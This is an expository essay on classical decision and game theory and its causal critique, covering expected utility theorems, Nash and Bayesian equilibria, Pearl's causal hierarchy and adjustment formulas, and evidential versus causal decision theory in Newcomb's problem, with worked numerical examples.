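# Beyond event probabilities: what classical decision and game theory may leave out

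## Expected utility, equilibrium and causal models: the background

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what will follow from its choice. Game theory extends the subject to cases where the result also depends on what other agents choose. The classical answer in both fields is to weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the act with the highest average. In *Causal Games and Causal Nash Equilibrium*, Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019) object that classical decision makers "only take into account probabilities of events" and so ignore causal information. They propose a decision theorem and an equilibrium concept for agents who do not know which causal model governs their surroundings.

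In this literature, an event is a set of possible states of the world to which the agent can give a probability, such as rain tomorrow or a patient's recovery. Someone may know exactly how often two events occur together without knowing whether either causes the other. A companion paper, *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making* (2019), uses an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Visits to the doctor and diagnoses of illness go together, so a person who knew only that might be tempted to avoid the doctor in order to avoid the diagnosis. If the objection is right, there must be pairs of situations in which the agent wants the same things and every event it considers has the same probability, yet the best act differs. An agent that relied only on those probabilities would act the same way in both situations and choose wrongly in one of them.

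### Expected utility

The modern theory rests on two theorems. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published theirs in 1944. It concerns choices between lotteries, meaning options whose possible outcomes come with stated probabilities. If lottery L yields outcome o₁ with probability p₁, o₂ with probability p₂ and so on, its expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

where the utility u(o) is a number for how much the agent values the outcome o. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not assume that people calculate this way. They started from preferences and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out, placed four conditions on them. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A (transitivity). If B lies between A and C in her ranking,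 some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B (continuity). And if she mixes two lotteries with the same third one in the same proportion, her preference between them does not flip (independence). An agent whose preferences meet all four ranks lotteries as if by expected utility, and only such an agent does. The preferences fix the utility function completely, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

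For example, a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella faces three possible outcomes: a very comfortable stroll (dry, with no umbrella to carry), a comfortable one (carrying an umbrella) and a miserable wet one. We assign the best outcome a utility of 10 and the worst 0, then find the gamble between them that she values as much as the middle outcome. If she values a comfortable stroll for certain as much as an 80% chance of the very comfortable stroll and a 20% chance of the wet one, the comfortable stroll has a utility of 8.

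| | No rain | Rain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the umbrella | very comfortable (10) | miserable and wet (0) |
| Take the umbrella | comfortable (8) | comfortable (8) |

Now suppose she knows that the chance of rain is 30%. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and taking it has 8, so she takes it. She would leave it only if the chance of rain were below 20%.

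Usually nobody hands the agent a probability. Economists, following Frank Knight, call choice with given probabilities "choice under risk" and choice without them "choice under uncertainty", and it was for the latter that Leonard Savage devised the theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage's states are features of the world that the agent does not control and is unsure about: here, rain and no rain. Outcomes are the things she cares about. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state, which is to say a row of the table. The agent must rank all such functions, even ones that nobody could perform, like the "act" that yields a miserable wet stroll whatever the weather. If her ranking satisfies Savage's axioms, then there is exactly one probability function P over the states, together with a utility function u, such that she ranks any act f by

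U(f) = P(s₁)u(f(s₁)) + P(s₂)u(f(s₂)) + … + P(sₙ)u(f(sₙ))

where f(s) is the outcome of act f in state s.

The best known of the axioms is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same outcome whenever some event occurs, the preference between them should not depend on what that outcome is. Two other axioms let us infer beliefs from preferences. They require that the value of an outcome not depend on the state in which it occurs, and that the size of a prize not affect which event the agent prefers to bet on. Suppose the walker can choose between winning a prize if it rains and winning the same prize if she draws a red ball from an urn with 25 red balls in 100. If she prefers to bet on rain, she thinks rain is more than 25% likely. We then replace other balls with red ones, keeping the total at 100, until she is indifferent between the bets. If that happens at 30 red balls, her probability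 of rain is 30%. The calculation then gives 7 against 8, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, but Savage derives the 30% from her preferences instead of taking it as given.

### Games

A strategic game consists of a set of players, a set of acts for each, and each player's preferences over the possible combinations of acts. Everyone chooses without knowing what the others have chosen. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) uses a game of deterrence as its example. One side threatens to retaliate if attacked, and either means it or is bluffing. Its adversary either attacks or holds back. If the threat is real, an attack gives each side −1,000, while holding back gives the deterrer 1 and the adversary −1. If the threat is a bluff, an attack gives the deterrer −1 and the adversary 1, while holding back gives both 0. Each side's best act therefore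 depends on what the other does.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. The deterrence game has two in which neither player randomises: a real threat with no attack, and a bluff with an attack. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, also allowed mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over a player's acts. He applied a fixed-point theorem to the rule that takes any set of strategies to the players' best replies to it, and showed that some set must be among the best replies to itself. So every game with finitely many players and acts has at least one equilibrium. Mixing adds a third equilibrium to the deterrence game, in which the deterrer makes a real threat with probability 1/1000 and the adversary attacks with probability 1/1000. The deterrer's expected utility is then −0.001 whether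 or not it bluffs, and it calculates this by treating the attack as an event with a probability, as the walker did with the rain.

Players may also be uncertain about the game itself. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, describes two firms competing on price, neither of which knows the other's costs. Each firm's best price depends on what it believes about its rival's costs, what it believes the rival believes about its own, and so on without end. Harsanyi stopped this regress by imagining that a lottery assigns each player a type before play begins. A type covers everything private to that player, which here means its costs and what it knows about the rival. All players know the odds of the lottery, but each sees only its own type and uses conditional probability to work out how likely the others' types are. Suppose both firms have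 low costs with probability 0.4, both have high costs with probability 0.4, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 0.1. A firm with low costs then believes its rival's costs are low with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. Game theorists call this a Bayesian game. In its equilibrium, every type of every player has a strategy, and no type can raise its expected utility by switching strategies.

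### Causal models

Weather, rivals' moves and rivals' types all enter these calculations in the same way, as events with probabilities. Causal models add another kind of information, usually illustrated with a barometer, an example Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues take from the philosopher James Woodward. A low reading is a sign of a coming storm, but forcing the needle down does not cause one. Atmospheric pressure is a common cause of the reading and the storm, and neither affects the other (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causation and Manipulability*). Suppose that pressure is low on 20% of days, that the barometer always registers it correctly, and that a storm follows on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days.

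A Bayesian network is a graph joined to a probability distribution. Each variable is a node, arrows run into a variable from its "parents", and no chain of arrows leads back to where it started. The probability of any full combination of values is the product of each variable's probability given its parents. For the barometer this gives

P(pressure, reading, storm) = P(pressure) × P(reading | pressure) × P(storm | pressure)

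The arrows in such a network do not necessarily represent causes. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues point out that with only two variables, a and t, an arrow in either direction fits the same distribution, because the joint probability P(a, t) equals both P(a | t)P(t) and P(t | a)P(a). In a *causal* Bayesian network, the arrows run from cause to effect by definition.

A structural causal model goes further and states how each variable comes about. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four components: background variables that the model leaves unexplained, the variables that it does explain, an equation for each explained variable, and a probability distribution over the background. For the barometer, let W be a passing weather system, present with probability 0.2, and let V be a number drawn evenly between 0 and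 1 that stands for everything else that matters to storms. The equations are:

- Pressure is low if W is present, and normal otherwise.
- Reading is low if Pressure is low, and normal otherwise.
- Storm occurs if Pressure is low and V is below 0.8, or if Pressure is normal and V is below 0.1.

Once W and V have their values, everything else follows. All the chance in the model sits in the background variables.

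Pearl's do-operator represents an action that changes the system from outside. To compute the effect of do(Reading = low), we replace the equation for Reading with "Reading is low" and leave the other equations alone. On the graph, this removes every arrow into Reading. Reading does not appear in the equation for Storm, so the interventional probability of a storm, written P(storm | do(low)), stays at 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. The observational probability, written P(storm | low), is 0.8, because a low reading on an untouched barometer means low pressure.

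In a causal model, intervening on a variable can change its effects but not its causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill, where the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and the meat depends on the flame. If someone overrides the equation for the flame and fixes it at low (the entry suggests using kerosene and a match), the meat comes out rare, but the gas knob stays where it was.

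However, not every deliberate act is an intervention in this sense. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, an experimenter who checks the pressure and sets the needle to match leaves the correlation between needle and storm intact, even though the needle does not cause the storm. To break the correlation, the experimenter has to set the needle independently of the pressure, for instance by using a randomising device.

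Pearl sorted questions about a system into three levels, now often called the causal hierarchy. The barometer model gives a different answer at each.

| Level | Question | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observational | The needle is low. How likely is a storm? | 0.80 |
| Interventional | Someone forces the needle down. How likely is a storm? | 0.24 |
| Counterfactual | The needle was low and a storm came. Would it have come if someone had held the needle at normal? | Yes, with probability 1 |

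Answering the counterfactual question takes three steps. The first is to infer the background from the evidence: the reading was low, so W was present, and a storm came, so V was below 0.8. The second is to replace the equation for Reading with "Reading is normal". The third is to solve the equations again with the same W and V. Pressure is still low and V is still below 0.8, so the storm still comes. Without the evidence about that day, the probability of a storm would be 0.24 whether the needle was held at normal or at any other setting.

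The levels form a hierarchy because, according to the note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. A shop can't tell from its sales records alone what would happen if it doubled its prices, since customers may behave differently under the new ones. A controlled trial can't show how a particular treated patient would have fared without the drug, since nobody can run the trial again on the same patient. A complete structural causal model answers all three kinds of question, but people seldom have one. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that information from a lower level almost never determines the answers at a higher one.

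### Where a probability may be too little

An agent can have a probability for every event it cares about and still lack other information it needs, such as what its act would cause. Suppose the walker has always followed the weather forecast and has kept a diary. It rains on 30% of all days, but on only 5% of the days when she leaves her umbrella at home, because she leaves it when the forecast is good. One morning she has no forecast and uses the diary instead. If she puts 5% into the formula, leaving the umbrella scores 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 against 8 for taking it, so she leaves it. But leaving it does not affect whether it rains, so she needed P(rain | do(leave)), which is 30%. With that figure, leaving the umbrella scores only 7.

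Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues describe the classical agent in these terms. They read the classical theorems as saying that the agent weighs a consequence c of an act a by P(c | a), whereas an agent with causal information would use P(c | do(a)). Savage's formula, however, attaches probabilities to states that the agent does not control. Whether it must lead to the same error as the diary is a separate question.

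The agent may also lack any measure of how well supported a probability is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a dangerous summit. She may have good weather statistics for the region, but she still has to judge how far to trust the way they were collected and whether they apply to the day of her climb. Suppose two climbers both put the chance of a storm at 30%, one based on decades of records from that summit, the other because she had to name a number and had little evidence. If they value the outcomes alike, Savage's formula ranks their options the same way. Decision theorists call the second climber's situation ambiguity, because her evidence does not single out one probability distribution. A causal model of the weather would not necessarily help her. She already knows that her climbing does not affect the storm, but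 she still doesn't know whether the 30% estimate is reliable enough for a decision that could kill her.

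## Why the same event probabilities can call for different actions

A doctor may have records so extensive that nobody doubts the statistics, and still not know whether to prescribe. Suppose that half of all patients with some illness take a drug for it. Of those who take it, 80% recover. Of those who don't, 20% recover. The records then contain these shares of patients:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
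| --- | --- | --- |
| Took the drug | 40% | 10% |
| Did not take it | 10% | 40% |

Recovery has a utility of 1 and failure to recover 0. The drug's side effects subtract 0.1 in either case. The doctor has to decide whether to treat a new patient.

### Two models of the same records

In model A, the drug works. Whether a patient takes it depends on something unrelated to the illness, such as whether the local pharmacy has it in stock. She recovers with probability 0.8 if she takes it and 0.2 if she doesn't. Treating the new patient is therefore worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and not treating her is worth 0.2.

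In model B, the drug does nothing. The illness has a mild form and a severe form, each affecting half of patients, and the records don't show who had which. Everyone with the mild form recovers and nobody with the severe form does. The drug is hard to keep down, so 80% of mild patients take it but only 20% of severe ones. Out of 100 patients:

| | Took it, recovered | Took it, did not recover | Did not take it, recovered | Did not take it, did not recover |
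| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild form | 40 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Severe form | 0 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| All patients | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

The bottom row matches the records exactly. But the new patient has a 50% chance of the mild form whether or not the doctor treats her, so treating her is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and not treating her is worth 0.5.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P(recovery \| drug) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
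| P(recovery \| no drug) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| P(recovery \| do(drug)) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| P(recovery \| do(no drug)) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Expected utility of treating | **0.7** | 0.4 |
| Expected utility of not treating | 0.2 | **0.5** |

The last two rows weight outcomes by their interventional probabilities. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues credit this rule to Pearl and present it as a causal version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for an agent who knows the causal model. A doctor who used the observational probabilities instead would treat under both models, and in model B she would lose 0.1 per patient. More records of the same kind would not help her, because the four percentages would be the same under either model. She could assign each model a probability, but the records would never change those probabilities.

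Both calculations assume that the form of the illness does not influence the doctor's decision. If the patient chose for herself, her wanting the drug might be a sign that she had the mild form. Whether she should count that in the drug's favour is the kind of question Newcomb's problem raises.

### Arrows that can point either way

A Bayesian network can fit the doctor's records with its arrow pointing either way, as it can for any two variables. The arrow can run from drug to recovery, starting with the half of patients who take the drug, or from recovery to drug, starting with the half who recover. Of the patients who recovered, 80% took the drug, compared with 20% of those who didn't.

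In a causal model, the effect of an intervention depends on the direction of the arrow. If the drug causes recovery, do(drug) raises the chance of recovery to 0.8. If recovery causes people to take the drug (perhaps as a tonic once they feel better), do(drug) cuts the arrow into the drug and leaves the chance of recovery at 0.5. The doctor should therefore treat only in the first case.

Recording more variables does not necessarily settle the direction. Bareinboim and colleagues show this with a chain of three variables and no hidden common cause. To give their example a medical reading, suppose the records also show whether each patient had a good appetite. Perhaps the drug restores appetite, and eating well clears the infection. Or perhaps the infection clears by itself, appetite returns, and patients who are eating again take the drug because it has to go down with food. Let each link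 hold in 90% of cases, with half of patients at either value of the first variable. The two chains then produce the same probability for all eight combinations of drug, appetite and infection, because

P(drug) × P(appetite | drug) × P(clear | appetite) = P(clear) × P(appetite | clear) × P(drug | appetite)

If the drug comes first in the chain, the infection clears with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 when the drug is given and 0.18 when it is withheld. If the infection comes first, the probability is 0.5 whether or not the drug is given. With the same utilities as before, treating has the higher expected utility when the drug comes first (0.72 against 0.18), and withholding has the higher expected utility when the infection comes first (0.5 against 0.4).

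Observational probabilities can rule out some causal graphs, but often not enough of them to determine what the doctor should do. For example, these records rule out a graph in which the drug and the infection each affect appetite and have no other connection. If that graph were right, taking the drug and clearing the infection would be unrelated in the records, but they are strongly related.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

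Bareinboim and colleagues proved that such examples are typical. Their causal hierarchy theorem concerns a fixed, finite set of observed variables and all the structural causal models that could generate them. If one of these models is the true one, a level of the causal hierarchy "collapses" to a lower level when every model that matches the true one on all questions at the lower level also matches it on all questions at the higher level. If the interventional level collapsed to the observational one, we could infer every effect of every action from the correlations. The theorem is that for almost every choice of true model, no level collapses to a lower one.

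"Almost" has a precise meaning here. We group models with the same counterfactual probabilities into one class and represent each class as a point whose coordinates encode those probabilities. The points fill a region of a finite-dimensional space. The points where a collapse occurs have zero volume in that region, just as a line on a sheet of paper has zero area. If we drew a model at random from any smooth distribution over the region, the probability of a collapse would be zero.

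There are exceptions. Suppose a fair coin determines X, and Y always copies X. Any model with the same observational and interventional probabilities must also have Y copying X in every case, which fixes all the counterfactuals. Deterministic mechanisms like this have zero volume among the possible models, but that doesn't make them rare in practice, since people build switches to work this way. These exceptions arise only between interventions and counterfactuals. Ibeling and Icard (2021) state in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that observational probabilities never determine all the interventional ones without further assumptions, so the doctor's problem has no such exceptions.

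The proof has two parts. To show that observational probabilities do not determine the effects of interventions, it is enough to find, for any true model, a rival with the same observational probabilities but different effects. If some observed variable affects another in the true model, the rival has a single background variable that sets all the observed ones, with the same probabilities as in the true model, so that no observed variable affects any other. Model B is roughly such a rival to model A.

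If no observed variable affects another in the true model, the rival needs an effect that leaves no trace in the data. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which half of patients take a drug, half recover, and the two are unrelated. The drug may simply be useless. But suppose the patients fall into four equal groups:

- One group takes the drug and would recover with or without it.
- One group takes it and would not recover either way.
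- One group doesn't take it and would recover either way.
- One group doesn't take it, doesn't recover, and would have recovered with it.

The records look the same as they would for a useless drug, yet giving this drug to everyone would raise recovery from 50% to 75%. If treatment itself subtracts 0.1 from the value of the outcome, treating is worth 0.65 and not treating is worth 0.5. With a useless drug, treating would be worth only 0.4. The doctor can therefore misjudge the drug's effect by relying on the records, whether or not they show a correlation.

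The proof separates interventions from counterfactuals by changing how individuals respond while keeping the result of every experiment the same. Suppose that half of patients recover with or without the drug and the other half never recover. Then move a small share of the patients who always recover into a group that recovers only with the drug, and an equal share of those who never recover into a group that recovers only without it. A trial would still find 50% recovery with the drug and 50% without, but the drug now determines whether some patients recover. Such changes are possible whenever the variables have some non-trivial probabilistic relationship, as they do in almost all models.

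*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) describes the theorem as establishing that *some* higher-level questions have no answer in lower-level information. Lower-level information can still answer others. In the doctor's records, for instance, 40% of patients took the drug and recovered, so treating everyone could not bring the recovery rate below 40% under any causal model.

The result rules out causal inference from lower-level data alone, however much data there is and however powerful the computer. Bareinboim and colleagues say explicitly that it does not prove causal inference impossible. People who bring causal assumptions to the data can often go further. For example, Ibeling and Icard mention that observational data determine the whole model if there are no hidden common causes, all relationships are linear and the random influences do not follow a bell curve. But someone has to justify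 the assumptions. Ibeling and Icard prove that no assumption strong enough to settle every counterfactual from experimental data can be verified statistically, even with unlimited experiments.

### Randomised choice

An agent can use observational probabilities safely when P(y | x) equals P(y | do(x)). The two are equal in model A, where the pharmacy's stock affects recovery only through the drug, but not in model B, because the form of the illness affects both who takes the drug and who recovers.

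Randomisation creates the equality deliberately. Suppose the doctor runs a trial in which a coin toss decides who takes the drug, and everyone complies. In the causal model, this replaces the equation for taking the drug with a coin toss unconnected to anything else. Under model B, half of the patients in each arm now have the mild form, so 50% recover with or without the drug. Under model A, the figures remain 80% with the drug and 20% without. She can therefore learn from the trial which model is right, at least on the question that matters to her.

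A randomised trial still leaves counterfactual questions open, because it does not identify how the outcomes of different acts are related in the same person (Wu and Wang, 2026, *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*). But Pearl's rule uses only the distribution of outcomes under each act separately. So if 50% recover in both arms and the doctor cannot distinguish the new patient from those in the trial, she does not need to know whether the drug affects nobody or saves some patients and harms equally many others.

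### Adjustment for observed common causes

When nobody can run a trial, the agent may still be able to correct for the common causes. Let z stand for the recorded features of a patient. The adjustment formula is

P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x, z₁)P(z₁) + P(y | x, z₂)P(z₂) + …

with one term for each possible value of z. The ordinary observational probability P(y | x) is a similar sum, but it weights each group by P(z | x), its share among the people who did x. Adjustment weights each group by its share of the whole population. If the doctor's records under model B had included the form of the illness, she would have found that mild patients always recover and severe ones never do, with or without the drug. The formula would then give 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5 for both acts, which is correct.

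In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, adjustment reverses the apparent effect. Some patients have a natural resistance to a disease, which no one can observe. Only resistant patients develop hypertension, and most of them do. Doctors usually give a certain drug to patients with hypertension and seldom to the rest. The drug helps resistant patients and kills the others. Their model implies these survival rates:

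| | Share of all patients | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hypertension | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
| No hypertension | 76.25% | 1.6% | 30.7% |

Overall, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who did not. But about 74% of the takers had hypertension, compared with under 24% of all patients. Adjusting for this gives

- with the drug: 1.00 × 0.2375 + 0.016 × 0.7625 ≈ 0.25
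- without it: 0.70 × 0.2375 + 0.307 × 0.7625 ≈ 0.40

Suppose survival is worth 1 and, as before, using the drug subtracts 0.1. With the unadjusted figures, giving the drug to everyone is better than giving it to no one (0.64 against 0.32). With the adjusted figures, giving it to no one is better (0.40 against 0.15). A doctor who can measure blood pressure should instead treat only the patients with hypertension, which is worth about 0.45 on average.

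The common cause in this example is resistance, which does not appear in the records. Adjusting for hypertension works because resistance influences the doctors' prescriptions only through hypertension. The general condition, Pearl's back-door criterion, is that the features in z are not effects of the act and that they block every path on the causal graph that connects act and outcome through an arrow *into* the act. Less formally, among patients with the same z, whether someone takes the drug must be unrelated to how she would fare with or without it, which statisticians call ignorability. The records must also include both takers and non-takers in every group, or the formula will lack the data it needs.

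The formula's result doesn't show whether the condition holds. In the appetite example, patients with a good appetite clear the infection 90% of the time whether or not they took the drug, and those with a poor appetite 10% of the time. Adjusting for appetite gives a 0.5 chance of recovery with or without the drug. That is right if the infection comes first in the chain. If the drug comes first, it works through appetite, so the adjustment removes its effect, and the doctor withholds a treatment that would raise the chance of recovery from 0.18 to 0.82. The event probabilities are the same in both cases, so she can't use them to decide whether to adjust. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) likewise says the main drawback of this approach is that ignorability can't be tested.

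A drug's effect can sometimes be estimated even when a hidden factor influences both who takes it and who recovers. Suppose the hidden factor is severity, the drug acts only by restoring appetite, and severity affects appetite only through who takes the drug. The doctor can then estimate the drug's effect on appetite directly, estimate appetite's effect on recovery by adjusting for who took the drug, and combine the two. This is called front-door adjustment. More generally, if the causal graph and the observational probabilities determine an effect, Pearl's do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting interventional probabilities, yields a formula for it. But the graph and probabilities do not always determine the effect. Bareinboim and colleagues construct two models with the same graph and the same observational probabilities, in which an act affects an outcome and a hidden factor affects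 both. If the act is a treatment and the outcome is recovery, treating everyone leads to a recovery rate of 62.5% in one model and 25% in the other.

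## Newcomb's problem and causal decision theory

Philosophers were making much the same objection to decision theory by the 1970s. Their target was a rule that Richard Jeffrey had published in 1965, in which the probability of a state can depend on the act:

V(a) = P(s₁ | a)u(a, s₁) + P(s₂ | a)u(a, s₂) + …

Here u(a, s) is the utility of doing a when the state is s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses an example to explain why the probabilities have to vary with the act. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she should not study. Her mistake is to ignore that studying makes passing more likely. Jeffrey's rule avoids this mistake because P(pass | study) is higher than P(pass | not study).

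But a high P(pass | study) means that studying is evidence of a pass, not necessarily that it helps. This is why philosophers call the theory built on Jeffrey's rule "evidential decision theory". The theory matches how Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues describe the classical agent.

### The two boxes

Robert Nozick published the standard test case in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already predicted her choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing.

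| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers, and let a dollar be worth one unit of utility. Jeffrey's rule then gives

- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

An evidential agent therefore takes one box. She would do the same with a far less accurate predictor, since she expects more money from one-boxing whenever the accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

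However, the predictor has finished, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque box. Whether it is full or empty, she leaves with $1,000 more if she takes both. David Lewis, one of the founders of causal decision theory, considered one-boxing part of "an irrational policy of managing the news", in which the agent acts to get good news about something she does not control.

The same conflict can arise without a predictor. *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (Egan, 2005) describes Susan, who is deciding whether to smoke in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. The two are correlated only because a lesion tends to cause both. To add some numbers, suppose that half of all people have the lesion. Of those, 80% smoke, compared with 20% of everyone else. Half of the people with the lesion get cancer, and nobody else does. Then 40% of smokers get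 cancer, but only 10% of non-smokers. If smoking is worth 10 to Susan and cancer −100, Jeffrey's rule gives −30 for smoking and −10 for abstaining, so she abstains. But abstaining does not lower her risk, which is 25% either way. With that figure, smoking scores −15 and abstaining −25, because all she changes by abstaining is that she loses the enjoyment of smoking.

If the patient in model B of the doctor's records made the decision herself by the same rule, she would take a drug that does nothing. A Prisoner's Dilemma between two people who think alike also has this structure, with the other player's act in place of the prediction.

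### Three versions of the causal rule

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, developed a proposal that Robert Stalnaker had made in a letter to Lewis. They replaced the conditional probability P(s | a) with the probability of a conditional statement, "if I did a, s would be the case", here written a > s:

U(a) = P(a > s₁)u(a, s₁) + P(a > s₂)u(a, s₂) + …

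They kept Jeffrey's V as a measure of how welcome the news of an act would be and used U to measure how well the act would serve the agent's goals.

In Newcomb's problem, let q be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. Since her act doesn't affect the box's contents, "if I took one box, the opaque box would be full" and "if I took both, it would be full" both have probability q. The expected payoff is 1,000,000q for one-boxing and 1,000,000q + 1,000 for two-boxing, so she should take both boxes whatever q is.

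This depends on how we read the conditional. In ordinary English we sometimes reason backwards from a supposed act to its causes. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of someone obsessive about sleep. We might truly say that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. On that reading, "if I took both boxes, the predictor would have foreseen it" could also be true, and the argument for two-boxing would fail. But the paper accepts that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate the reading they need, which holds the past fixed.

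The rule also works only if there is a fact about what would happen under each act. Gallow illustrates the problem in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*. Someone offers to sell you, for $100, a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. You would lose $99 or $100. But perhaps there is no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed. Then "if I took the bet, I would lose $99" and "if I took the bet, I would lose $100" are both false. Each has probability zero, so the bet scores zero and the rule permits you to take it.

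Brian Skyrms and Lewis got round this by dividing the possibilities into causal hypotheses. Lewis called them dependency hypotheses: each specifies as fully as possible how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does now. An act's expected utility is

U(a) = P(K₁)u(a, K₁) + P(K₂)u(a, K₂) + …

where K₁, K₂ and so on are the hypotheses. A hypothesis may assign chances to outcomes, in which case u(a, K) is itself an average over them. If you know the coin is fair, the bet scores −99.50.

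Schwarz's *IDT again* sets out two such hypotheses for Newcomb's problem. In the first, the box is empty, so one-boxing yields nothing and two-boxing yields $1,000. In the second, the box is full, so one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,001,000. If a causal agent gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. Egan points out that an evidential agent can use the same hypotheses but weights them by P(K | a) instead of P(K). She gives the full box a probability of 99% when evaluating one-boxing and 1% when evaluating two-boxing, while a causal agent uses the same probability for both.

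Lewis's formula gives the wrong answer if the states are not causal hypotheses. Suppose we describe Newcomb's problem with the states "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong". The first has a probability of 0.99 before we suppose either act, so the formula gives 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for both, just as Jeffrey's does. These states fail because the agent's act affects whether the prediction is right, though not what it was. Savage's formula has the same form as Lewis's, so its answer also depends on which states the agent uses.

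James Joyce (1999) proved a theorem that covers both evidential and causal decision theory. If an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, she ranks acts by expected utility. Whether the theory is evidential or causal depends on how we interpret the probability of an outcome on the supposition of an act. An evidential agent supposes an act by conditioning, which means she discards every possibility in which she does something else and rescales the probabilities of the rest. A causal agent supposes it by imaging, which means she moves the probability of each possibility in which she does something else to the most similar ones in which she does the act, guided by what the act could and could not affect.

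Say the agent initially thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both. The table shows what happens when she supposes that she takes both.

| | One box, full | One box, empty | Both, full | Both, empty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 49.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 49.5% |
| After conditioning | 0% | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| After imaging | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Imaging on two-boxing moves the 49.5% probability of "one box, full" to "both, full", because taking the second box would not empty the first. Two-boxing then has an expected value of 501,000, compared with 500,000 for one-boxing under the same procedure.

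Gallow proves that under suitable assumptions the three versions of causal decision theory give every act the same expected utility. Gibbard and Harper's version needs the strongest assumptions because it requires a definite outcome for each act. Lewis and Skyrms's version requires only definite chances, and Joyce's allows the chances to be indefinite too.

### Is a choice an intervention?

Causal models offer another way to calculate the expected payoffs. Suppose that half of people are disposed to take one box and half to take both, that everyone acts on their disposition, and that the predictor detects it 99% of the time. In the causal graph, arrows run from disposition to choice and from disposition to prediction. The operation do(both) sets the choice to two-boxing and removes the arrow into it. The opaque box is then full with probability 0.5, the same as under do(one), so the expected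 payoff from two-boxing is again $1,000 higher.

Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* describes two ways to turn this into a decision theory. One, which draws on Pearl's work, replaces P(s | a) with P(s | do(a)). Huber's *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning* proves that, for causal models without cycles, this gives the same probabilities as imaging. Each term concerns only one act, so the agent needs only interventional probabilities, even though Gibbard and Harper's rule is worded in terms of counterfactuals.

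Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed the other way in 1994, arguing that everyone should keep Jeffrey's formula. They add a variable to the graph, the intervention, which sets the choice and has no causes within the model. The agent conditions on the intervention instead of the act. By an axiom called the causal Markov condition, two variables in a suitably complete causal graph are unrelated unless one causes the other, they share a cause, or the agent already has evidence about a common effect. None of these is true of the intervention and the prediction, so intervening to take both boxes is not evidence that the opaque box is empty.

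Meek and Glymour suggest that causal and evidential theorists agree about how to choose but disagree about whether the agent's act is an intervention. In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, Hitchcock extends their proposal to show how causal graphs could help with other decision problems.

But it is unclear why the agent in Newcomb's problem should think she is intervening. If her disposition determines her choice, the choice stays correlated with the prediction, just as a barometer's needle stays correlated with the pressure when an experimenter sets it to match. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, observes that the agent knows the predictor foresees other people's choices and has no reason to consider herself an exception. If she applied Jeffrey's formula and thought there was even a 0.2% chance that her act was an ordinary, predictable one, one-boxing would score higher.

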